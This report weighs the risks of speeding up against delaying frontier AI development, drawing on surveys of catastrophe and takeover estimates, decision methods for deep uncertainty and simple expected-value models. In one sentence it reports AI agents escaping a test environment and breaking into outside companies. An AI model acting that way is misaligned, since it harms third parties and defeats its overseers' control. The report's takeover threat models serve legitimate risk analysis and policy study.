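# Choosing the pace of AI development when the risks of speed and of delay are both deeply uncertain

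## The choice of pace and the meaning of deep uncertainty

Governments, alliances of states and the leading AI companies can each speed up or delay the arrival of a given AI capability. A company can pause a training run. A government can pay for data centres or restrict the sale of the chips that training needs, and governments can do more together than alone. None of them knows whether speeding up or slowing down is more dangerous. Fast development may end in a catastrophe caused by AI, for instance if people lose control of systems they do not understand. Slow development leaves people exposed for longer to wars, pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might have reduced. Estimates of both risks differ by orders of magnitude, and there is no accepted way to combine them into one number.

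Statisticians, engineers and policy analysts have spent more than seventy years developing methods for choices of this kind, though for other problems, such as water supply and climate policy.

### Who wants which pace

On 28 July 2026 employees of the frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Because competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". On 29 July Nolan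 (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 signatories, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, later counted over 1,300. The signatories want the tools to exist in case a slowdown "ever becomes necessary", in Nolan's words, but did not ask for one now.

Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, when Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in its *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and that the company expects to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and has long favoured acceleration, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's agents had just escaped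 a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, goes further and wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

On the other side, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that delay also risks lives, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure much of what kills them. Bostrom, a philosopher, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation, since going without it is dangerous too. In many versions of his model, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, argues for speed because of rivalry with China. In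 June he said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In July he took the performance of the Chinese model Kimi K3 as further support, while allowing for "addressing risks in a targeted way", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

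The positions overlap. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government should have the power to block unsafe models, but he also warns that a country three years behind a rival in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Favaro and Clark concede that a slowdown that only lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

Sacks's objection applies mostly to a unilateral slowdown. If one country waits and its rival does not, the rival may develop the capability at about the same time, and waiting will have added little safety. A coordinated slowdown would delay the capability for everyone, so the objection is much weaker against it. But compliance would be hard to verify because, as Anthropic points out, training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

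### Terms

Pace means how soon developers build AI systems of a given capability. "Faster" and "slower" compare the dates at which two plans reach the same capability, so AI could improve more quickly under the slower plan than it does today. IFP, which finds the word "pacing" vague, proposes that developers move people and computing power away from the riskiest automated research once that research crosses a set threshold. It says progress under this rule might still be much faster than it is today.

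AI risk, *p*, is the probability that fast development ends in a catastrophe caused by AI. Delay risk, *q*, is the probability that delay allows a catastrophe that earlier advanced AI would have prevented, such as an engineered pandemic that AI-designed vaccines would have stopped. A slower pace is attractive only to the extent that it lowers AI risk. The risk reduction, *r*, is the share of AI risk that a delay removes, perhaps by giving safety researchers more time.

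The cost of delay, by contrast, consists of the ordinary losses from waiting, such as deaths from disease and lost income. Bostrom's daily deaths count here only to the extent that AI would prevent them, and his remarks about war and new bioweapons belong under delay risk. The distinction matters because the cost of delay grows steadily, while delay risk is the chance of a disaster. Someone might accept a large, steady loss to make a catastrophe less likely, but refuse to reduce one risk of catastrophe by increasing another.

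A future is one complete set of values for everything uncertain, such as an AI risk of 10%, a delay risk of 1% and a risk reduction of one half. A strategy is the plan the decision maker chooses to follow, without control over which future they are in. It can be fixed ("develop at full speed") or conditional ("develop at full speed until a model fails a certain test").

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

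The economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in 1921. Risk in his sense is measurable. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a 2014 World Bank paper by Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, gives the example of car crashes, where long records show how often drivers crash. Under Knightian uncertainty, one can name the possible outcomes but has no sound basis for their odds. John Maynard Keynes later gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as examples.

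Deep uncertainty is a wider idea. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American research institute RAND, define it as the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the models that describe how the main driving forces shape the long-term future
- the probability distributions for the key variables in those models
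- how to value the alternative outcomes

The choice of pace meets every condition for deep uncertainty. There is no agreed model of what happens once AI systems do most AI research. IFP says full automation might bring a dramatic acceleration or might only keep the present trend going. Without an agreed model, there is little basis for assigning probabilities. People also value the outcomes differently. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only the interests of people now alive. Someone who also counts all later generations will give far more weight to the survival of the species. Bostrom argued in 2003 that on this view even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction.

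Kalra and colleagues treat Knightian and deep uncertainty as the same thing, but deep uncertainty also covers disagreement between parties, which matters for AI. Knight was concerned with what can be measured at all. Suppose one laboratory head is confident that AI risk is 1% and another is just as confident that it is 30%. Each has a probability to work with, but a committee on which both sit has no agreed figure, so it faces deep uncertainty. Lempert's shorter definition, in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* (2014), includes this kind of disagreement but leaves out values: the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the model that links their actions to consequences or the prior probabilities of its key inputs.

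### Agreeing on assumptions or on decisions

Analysts usually list the options, estimate what each would lead to, weight every outcome by its probability and recommend the option with the best average. Lempert and colleagues grant that this is the only logically consistent way to decide when its assumptions hold. But everyone has to accept the probabilities before the comparison can start, which is why Kalra and colleagues call the method an "agree-on-assumptions" process.

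Agreement on probabilities is hard to reach for long-range questions and not worth much once reached. Forecasters are overconfident even at short range. From 1993 to 2010, professional forecasters in the United States gave a range meant to contain the next year's economic growth nine times out of ten. The result fell outside it in six of the eighteen years, roughly three times as often as it should have. They were forecasting only one year ahead, and growth has a long statistical record, while AI risk has none. The parties also have reasons to distort the probabilities. Lempert and colleagues argue that once each side knows which assumptions favour which policy, it will choose the probabilities that support what it already wants. A company with revenue at stake might do this, as might a campaigner who wants a ban.

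Kalra and colleagues propose an "agree-on-decisions" process, in which the parties compare options under many different assumptions and need to agree only at the end, on what to do. Planners choosing between mobile and centralised vaccination clinics, for example, would work out the cost of delivering a vaccination through each under many assumptions about where people live and what travel costs them. They would then look for the kind of clinic that stays cheaper over the widest range of assumptions, without first having to settle which assumptions are right.

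To apply the analysis to pace, one would first identify the values of AI risk, delay risk and risk reduction at which the slower strategy does better. The two laboratory heads might still disagree about pace but both support a measure that helps in either case and has little downside. IFP reasons similarly. It accepts that the risks of automated AI research are poorly understood, so it proposes measures that would be useful even if those risks turn out small, such as technology for verifying how others use their AI hardware. *Pacing the Frontier* could likewise attract people with very different estimates of the odds because it calls only for an option. Deciding whether to use the tools once they exist is harder than preparing them, because any measure then has a significant downside on at least one of the two views.

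Four methods can be used for that harder decision without an agreed set of probabilities. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares strategies by their regret, meaning how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best available one would have done. It picks the strategy whose largest regret over all futures is smallest. Info-gap theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed in engineering, measures how wrong the best estimates can be before a strategy fails a stated requirement. Robust decision making (RDM) uses computers to test strategies against many futures, find where they fail and revise them. Lempert and Popper trace it to their work at RAND in the early 1990s on climate change and on the post-communist economies of eastern Europe. Adaptive planning sets a first step together with signposts, the observable signs that will trigger a change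 of plan. It grew largely out of work on transport and water management in the Netherlands.

### Climate policy as a precedent

Much of this work developed around climate policy, which is also the closest precedent for the choice of pace. In the 1990s governments knew neither how much damage warming would do nor how much it would cost to prevent. Forecasts of the Kyoto Protocol's economic effect on the United States ranged from a loss of 3% of national output to a small gain. *When We Don't Know the Costs or the Benefits* (Lempert and two co-authors, 1996) addressed this double uncertainty with computer experiments that allowed for both abrupt climate change and breakthroughs that would make cutting emissions cheap. With AI, the unknown harm is the catastrophe that a slower pace might avert, and the unknown on the other side is the cost of delay together with delay risk.

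The politics are similar too. Many governments with different interests have to act, and each would prefer that the others bear the cost. Kalra and colleagues observe that people reluctant to deal with climate change have cited uncertainty as a reason to postpone action. Both sides of the AI dispute can use that argument, citing uncertainty about the risks of AI as a reason not to slow down or uncertainty about the risks of delay as a reason not to hurry.

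The comparison with climate change is weakest on timing. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for decades or centuries and power plants run for decades, so some climate damage is hard to undo, but the same inertia gives governments time to change course. The National Academies' *Informing an Effective Response to Climate Change* (2010) therefore recommends iterative risk management, in which governments act on what they know and update their strategy as they learn more. Governments have much less time to do this with AI. IFP estimates that the length of the software tasks models can complete doubles roughly every seven months, and Anthropic's more recent estimate is every four months. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act. If a law takes three years to pass, the systems it governs will by then handle tasks about 35 times as long as when drafting began at the slower rate,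 or about 500 times as long at the faster rate.

The more serious difficulty is correcting mistakes. A decade of bad climate policy leaves the next government with worse options, but it still has some. In one of the futures that Anthropic describes, small faults in the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend) compound as the models build their successors, until people lose control of them. Changing policy after that would not help, so the evidence that justifies a change has to come earlier. Climate scientists can look for such warnings using settled physics and a long record of measurements, but nobody has the equivalent for AI systems that do not yet exist.

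Excessive caution also has different consequences in the two cases. A government that builds a dike too high mostly wastes money, while one that slows AI too much may leave the world without the means to stop a pandemic. It is therefore unclear, before any analysis, which pace of AI development is the cautious one.

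## How far estimates of the two risks differ

Published figures for AI risk range from below 0.01% to 99.9%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the lowest to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the highest to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence. There are far fewer estimates of the risk of delay, and parts of it appear to have none.

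### Estimates of AI risk

The best-known figures come from the research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. One question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 people who answered it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers.

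Grace, who leads the survey, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of these questions, while Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in 2026. According to Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a compilation of published estimates, the median among 1,580 researchers had doubled to 10%.

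Forecasters with a good record give much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, who have done unusually well at predicting events over months or a few years. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the AI experts put it at 3%.

Near the other end, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if takeoff happens at full speed. Takeoff here means the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at almost every cognitive task, which lasts 1.5 years in this example. The group offers the number "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. But the number is close to what its members believe. Daniel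 Kokotajlo, who leads the group, considers loss of control more likely than not under current race conditions, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Several people from the leading AI companies gave estimates of extinction risk in 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no time frame, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. All three chose to speak in public, so their figures are weak evidence of what a typical colleague believes.

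Two other surveys measured researchers' worries and policy preferences rather than their probability estimates. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and asked in an open question what worried them most about AI. The team concludes in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers gave little sign of concern about an existential threat. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that in November more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Their estimates of the risk can't be inferred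 from this, because one person might want to slow down at a risk of 2% and another only at 50%.

### Different questions and different beliefs

Some of these people's views are closer together than their estimates, because they answered different questions. Globaia counts at least four: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly.

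Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how severe an event must be to count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers after seeing those of the group. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. Either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion could count as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can cause a loss that large. An expert could accept these estimates and also the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction.

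Estimates of AI risk also depend on what people assume about pace. *p* assumes fast development, but most surveys ask about AI in general, so the answers also cover futures in which governments slow it down or it stalls. For anyone who expects some restraint, the survey answer therefore understates *p*. Suppose someone gives a full-speed takeoff a 20% chance, expects it to end in takeover 75% of the time, and sees no danger otherwise. Their overall figure is 15%, close to the AI Impacts mean, although they agree with the AI Futures Project about how dangerous speed is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) overlooks this difference when it uses 15% from the surveys as the risk that a state runs by racing.

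Estimates also depend on who answers. The audience at a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on nearly the same question as the AI Impacts researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to people choosing to attend. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had advanced for two more years.

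The estimates cover different periods, but this explains little of the difference between them. When AI Impacts limited the question to the next hundred years, the mean was 14.4%, only slightly below the 16.2% it obtained with no limit. The period also doesn't explain the gap between Hubinger and the superforecasters, whose 0.38% covers everything up to 2100, including the decade to which Hubinger gives more than 10%. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the superforecasters' figure comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, as Globaia calculates, and Hubinger's to about 1 in 95. These yearly figures differ by a factor of about 200, compared with 26 for the original estimates. However, the superforecasters answered four years earlier than Hubinger, before the release of ChatGPT.

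Much real disagreement remains. The AI Impacts respondents had all published in the field and read the same wording, yet some answered 0% and others 70% or more. In the tournament, the estimates of experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of about eight on an identical question. One source of disagreement is what happens after AI automates AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They agreed that AI could improve itself recursively, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that explosive growth would follow.

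There is little data that could settle the matter. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measure what models can do. A high score on a hacking test shows that a model could help an attacker, but estimating the probability of harm also requires knowing who would use the model, what they would attack, and how well the defences would hold.

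### The parts of delay risk

Delay could allow a catastrophe in several ways. A war, a pandemic or some other disaster could strike before AI can prevent it. A less careful rival could take the lead. The delay could also end abruptly, with capability then rising faster than it would have without the delay.

Only the background dangers have numbers, and the usual source is *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, sets Ord's figures against AI risk. They are probabilities per century of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects:

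- engineered pandemics: 1 in 30
- dangers of human origin that nobody has foreseen: 1 in 30
- other dangers of human origin: 1 in 50
- nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage: 1 in 1,000 each
- natural pandemics: 1 in 10,000
- asteroids, supervolcanoes and all other natural dangers: about 1 in 10,000 together

If the risks Ord estimates other than AI are independent, they combine to 8.7% a century, a little less than the 10% he gives for AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a plan to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Spreading the 8.7% evenly over a century gives 0.9% for those ten years. Almost all of that comes from engineered pandemics and from dangers that are unforeseen or loosely defined. Nuclear war, environmental damage and natural dangers contribute 0.03 percentage points.

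The 0.9% is the total background risk over those ten years, so earlier AI could prevent at most that much. Superintelligence that arrived in 2030 would need time to build defences and might be unable to stop a war that a government wanted. If it could avert half of these disasters, this part of delay risk would be 0.45%. AI can also add to the background dangers, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen, so delay could make some of them less likely.

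The bound is uncertain because the danger from engineered pandemics may grow as the tools spread, so the next ten years could carry more than a tenth of the century's risk. Ord also counts only existential catastrophes. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be more likely than one that destroyed it, and many people would want to count it in delay risk. They would then have to include AI disasters of the same size in *p*.

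Many people argue that rivals are a danger, but apparently no one has estimated how large the danger is. The US Treasury holds that the country cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The AI Futures Project does estimate how long the United States could pause without losing its lead. It puts that lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. To get from this to a probability of catastrophe, one would also need to know how likely the United States is to give up its lead, how much less careful the new leader would be, and how often this would end in disaster. Roussel and colleagues include a rival's victory in their game-theoretic model as a loss on a scale from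 0 to 1, but give no evidence about how likely it is.

A coordinated slowdown would remove most of this danger, but it is unclear how many developers would have to join. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, 46% of respondents expected the ability to develop frontier AI to stay with a few actors until 2035, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. If it does spread that widely, an agreement between the United States and China could not hold for ten years without many more signatories.

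A sudden jump at the end of a delay would come from computing power that had accumulated during it, which researchers call a hardware overhang. McAleese expects that cheap, plentiful hardware would let more laboratories build superintelligence, including some too poor to employ safety staff. The AI Futures Project warns that chips kept out of AI development by an international agreement could drive a very fast takeoff once the agreement broke down. Neither gives a probability. The risk would depend heavily on what the rules limit, since a limit on making chips leaves fewer to accumulate than a limit on using them. Including this danger in *q* and also lowering *r* because of it would count it twice.

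The 0.9% figure leaves out two parts of delay risk, so the full risk could be far higher. For someone who sees a 5% chance that a unilateral pause would both hand the lead to a reckless rival and end in catastrophe, the total delay risk is above 5%.

### How much safety a delay buys

Surveys cover the size of AI risk but rarely the share of it that a delay would remove. The gain from delay is the risk (*p*) multiplied by that share (*r*). If AI risk is 10%, a delay that removes 2% of it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, and one that removes half of it lowers the chance by 5 points. A 25-fold uncertainty about *r* therefore makes the gain as uncertain as a 25-fold uncertainty about *p* would.

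McAleese offers one of the few direct guesses: superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. A one-year delay would therefore remove 2% of the original risk, and a ten-year delay 20%. McAleese calls the numbers very uncertain and hopes only that they are the right order of magnitude. Research might slow once the easier problems are solved, or speed up as more people join and the models they study become more like the dangerous ones.

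Comparing whole policies gives larger figures. Under the AI Futures Project's preferred rules, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, which the company would have to keep below a set limit. In the group's example, these rules cut the chance of takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China, a reduction of 47%. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts takeover risk at 75% where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort and 7% under the plan with the most political support, a reduction of 91%. Time accounts for only part of either reduction. The assessors' limit would also push companies to withdraw models that misbehave and to choose safer designs, and Greenblatt's plans also differ in how many people and institutions take the problem seriously.

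The AI Futures Project also argues that a month gained late in the takeoff is worth much more than a month gained now, because capable AI systems could by then help with safety research. If so, *r* depends on when the delay happens as well as on its length. Holding AI research to a fixed small share of computing power would add most of its extra time early, when it is less useful.

*r* could also be close to zero. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that some of the danger arises each time a developer trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. This danger depends on how far capability advances, not how fast, so spreading the same steps over more years reduces it only if researchers use the time to learn something that makes the next step safer.

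On McAleese's figures, a year of delay cuts AI risk by one percentage point and adds less than a tenth of a point of background risk, so waiting is better by a factor of about eleven. If AI risk is instead 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, rather than McAleese's 50%, and a year of delay still cuts that risk by 2%, the cut is less than 0.01 points and waiting is worse by about the same factor. However, this second calculation combines the superforecasters' estimate for AI with Ord's for everything else, and anyone who thinks Ord greatly overestimates the risk from AI may well think he overestimates the risk from pandemics too.

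### Whether experts are converging

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) put similar questions to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. On average, the experts gave an 18% chance that machines able to do most human jobs would lead to an existential catastrophe. The comparable AI Impacts figure for 2023 is the mean, 16.2%. The questions and respondents differed, but the average seems to have changed little over a decade of rapid progress. The median in the AI Impacts surveys rose from 5% to 10% in a little over a year. This shows greater concern, but there is no sign of the narrower spread that would indicate greater agreement.

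Some people have changed their views more clearly on the timing than on the odds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists an estimate of 46% from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback. By September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

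*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but that beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent. Waiting for agreement is risky if the events that would bring it about are themselves dangerous. Argument alone has not been enough so far. Participants in the 2022 tournament were asked to persuade one another, and the two groups still finished far apart.

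Language models, by contrast, give similar answers. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 of them, from 33 developers, five times at each available reasoning setting. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Models released since March 2026 were closer together than older ones. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers, from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. The 241 models' answers are not independent. The models learned from much the same human writing, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Their median also matches both Ord's figure and the latest AI Impacts median. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among people, which matters when an official asks a chatbot how large the risk is.

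Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it, but forecasts of AI progress are easier to judge, and they have mostly moved toward earlier dates. The median expert in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave an even chance of machines able to do most human jobs by 2040, and a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Members of the AI Futures Project now have medians between 2027 and 2030 for the full automation of coding, and *AI 2040* assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention. Most of the 111 security practitioners and policymakers in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expect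 systems resembling general human-level AI within a few years.

The comparison is rough because the forecasts come from different people and concern different milestones. But unbiased forecasters should revise their dates later about as often as earlier, so a run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that the old dates were too late. That is a reason to be wary of low estimates of AI risk that assume advanced AI is far away, but it is not evidence for high estimates, since fast progress does not show that the resulting systems will escape control.

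### A range for each unknown

The values below are for a delay of about ten years where the source allows. The values for *q* come from spreading Ord's figures evenly over the century and assuming that earlier AI would have prevented every disaster counted. They leave out rivals and sudden jumps. The middle and high values for *r* include the effect of other safety measures.

| | Low | Middle | High |
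|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk, *p* | 0.38%: superforecasters in Globaia, extinction by 2100 | 10%: median AI researcher in Globaia, extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 75%: AI Futures Project, takeover in a full-speed takeoff |
| Delay risk, *q* | 0.03%: Ord in McAleese, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural dangers | 0.3%: Ord in McAleese, engineered pandemics | 0.9%: Ord in McAleese, all dangers other than AI |
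| Risk reduction, *r* | 20%: McAleese, ten more years of alignment research | 47%: AI Futures Project, US limits on each company's risk | 91%: Greenblatt, most political support compared with almost no effort |

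## A simple model of the choice and its expected value

Take a decision maker with two options. Fast develops the most capable AI as soon as possible, and Slow reaches the same capability about ten years later. Under Fast, humanity avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*. Under Slow it has to get through two dangers, one after the other. It survives the delay with probability 1 − *q*, and then it faces an AI risk that the delay has cut from *p* to (1 − *r*)*p*. The chance of surviving both is

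(1 − *q*)(1 − (1 − *r*)*p*)

If the AI risk is 5%, the delay risk is 1%, and going slow halves the AI risk, the chance of survival is 95% under Fast and 96.5% under Slow.

A higher delay risk makes Slow worse and leaves Fast as it was, so for any *p* and *r* there is a delay risk at which the two are equal. Setting 1 − *p* equal to the expression for Slow and solving for *q* gives this break-even value:

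*q*\* = *rp* / (1 − (1 − *r*)*p*)

Slow is better than Fast when the delay risk is below the break-even value *q*\*. With *r* at one half and *p* at 5%, *q*\* is 2.5/97.5, or 2.6%. When AI risk is small, the denominator is close to 1, so *q*\* is roughly *rp*, the amount of AI risk that the delay removes. With *r* still at one half, *q*\* is 0.05% at an AI risk of 0.1% and 33% at an AI risk of 50%.

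### Averaging over the ranges

Let the AI risk *p* range from 0.1% to 50% and the delay risk *q* from 0.01% to 10%, with *r* fixed at one half. These ranges are illustrative, and the range for *q* extends well above Ord's 0.9% to allow for reckless rivals and sudden jumps in capability. When *p* is above 18%, Slow is better for every *q* in the range, but no *p* in the range is low enough to make Fast better for every *q*.

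To compare expected values, the decision maker must assign probabilities to the values of *p* and *q*. When a range covers several orders of magnitude, one way to do this is to spread belief evenly on a log scale, so that *p* is as likely to lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. The mean is then the difference between the ends of the range divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. This gives a mean of 8.0% for *p* and 1.4% for *q*. If *p* and *q* are independent, putting these means into the formulas gives a survival probability of 92.0% for Fast and 94.6% for Slow.

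The high end of the range for *p* drives this answer. The geometric middle of the range is 2.2%, and the mean is over three times as large. Values above 10% make up only a quarter of the spread but contribute 80% of the mean. If the range for *p* stopped at 10% instead of 50%, Fast would win, by 97.9% to 97.5%. So the verdict depends on how seriously one takes an AI risk between 10% and 50%, which is where some of the sharpest disagreement lies. (Whether anyone should average over such disagreement at all is a separate dispute.)

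The result also depends on the shape of the spread. Spreading belief evenly on an ordinary scale raises the means to 25% and 5%, and Slow then leads by eight points instead of under three. Correlation between the two risks matters much less. Even if *p* and *q* always rose and fell together, the chance of survival under Slow would rise by only about 0.1 points. The result is also sensitive to *r*. At the log-scale means, a delay must remove at least 17% of AI risk to be worthwhile, and McAleese guesses that ten more years of alignment research would remove 20%, only just above that threshold.

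The example leaves out the ordinary losses caused by delay. With the same mean estimates, Slow remains the better choice only if ten years of these losses amount to less than 2.8% of the value of surviving. The example also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. If the catastrophe risked by delay were a pandemic that humanity recovered from and that was half as bad as the AI catastrophe, the break-even delay risk would roughly double.

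### State risk and step risk

The example also includes only two dates. Several published models let the date vary, and they rely on a distinction between state risk and step risk that McAleese takes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk, such as the risk of nuclear war or an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as the world remains vulnerable to it. Step risk comes from a particular advance, such as the first superintelligence, and does not grow with time spent waiting.

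AI risk is a step risk, meaning it comes from making a transition. Delay brings both state risks, which build up over time, and the step risks of other inventions, such as easily engineered pathogens. On Ord's figures, state risks add 0.003% a year, about 1/300 of the reduction in AI risk that McAleese expects from a year of alignment research. If state risk were the only drawback of waiting, a thousand-year delay to superintelligence could be justified.

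The step risks of other technologies are much larger, and they support an argument for developing superintelligence first. If it is safe, it can help people through the later inventions, whereas if it comes last, people must face each of those without its help and then face AI as well. McAleese replies that developing AI earlier leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the gain. Delaying the other dangerous technologies would improve the order without reducing that time.

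Pausing AI development postpones its step risk, but state risk continues. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* therefore notes that a pause in which nobody learns anything only adds danger.

### When to stop waiting

The simplest timing model in the literature that Bostrom reviews is one that Binder published in 2021. Suppose humanity runs a background risk of *h* a year until superintelligence arrives, and the risk from launching it starts at *p* and shrinks at a steady rate *k*. If launch comes after *T* years, the chance that all goes well is

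e^(−*hT*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*kT*))

The first factor is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. Another year of waiting reduces the first by a proportion *h*, the background risk, and raises the second. Binder's rule is to launch when the proportional yearly gain in the second factor has fallen to *h*. If *h* is constant and AI risk falls at a constant proportional rate *k*, that happens when AI risk reaches *h*/(*h* + *k*).

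Ord's figures for dangers other than AI add up to about 0.1% a year. If safety work cuts AI risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to 0.9%. Reaching that level takes 38 years if the risk starts at 50%, or 22 years if it starts at 10%.

Without safety progress, *k* is zero and waiting only adds background risk, so the best launch date is today, no matter how dangerous the launch is. A higher background risk also shortens the wait. A government that believed it had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year would launch once AI risk fell to 8.7%, nine times the level that is best for humanity. A new safety technique that cut AI risk from 12% to 6% would make that government willing to launch when it would otherwise have waited, which could leave humanity in more danger.

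### Counting the lives of people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper asks what would maximise the life expectancy of people who already exist. Its first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age a little over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to 1,400 years of life. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy as long as

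(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 97%.

The threshold depends on how many years superintelligence would add to a life. If it added 20 years instead of 1,360, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Comparing a launch with never launching is a lenient test, because someone who would accept a 90% risk rather than never have superintelligence might still wait ten years if waiting lowered the risk to 50%.

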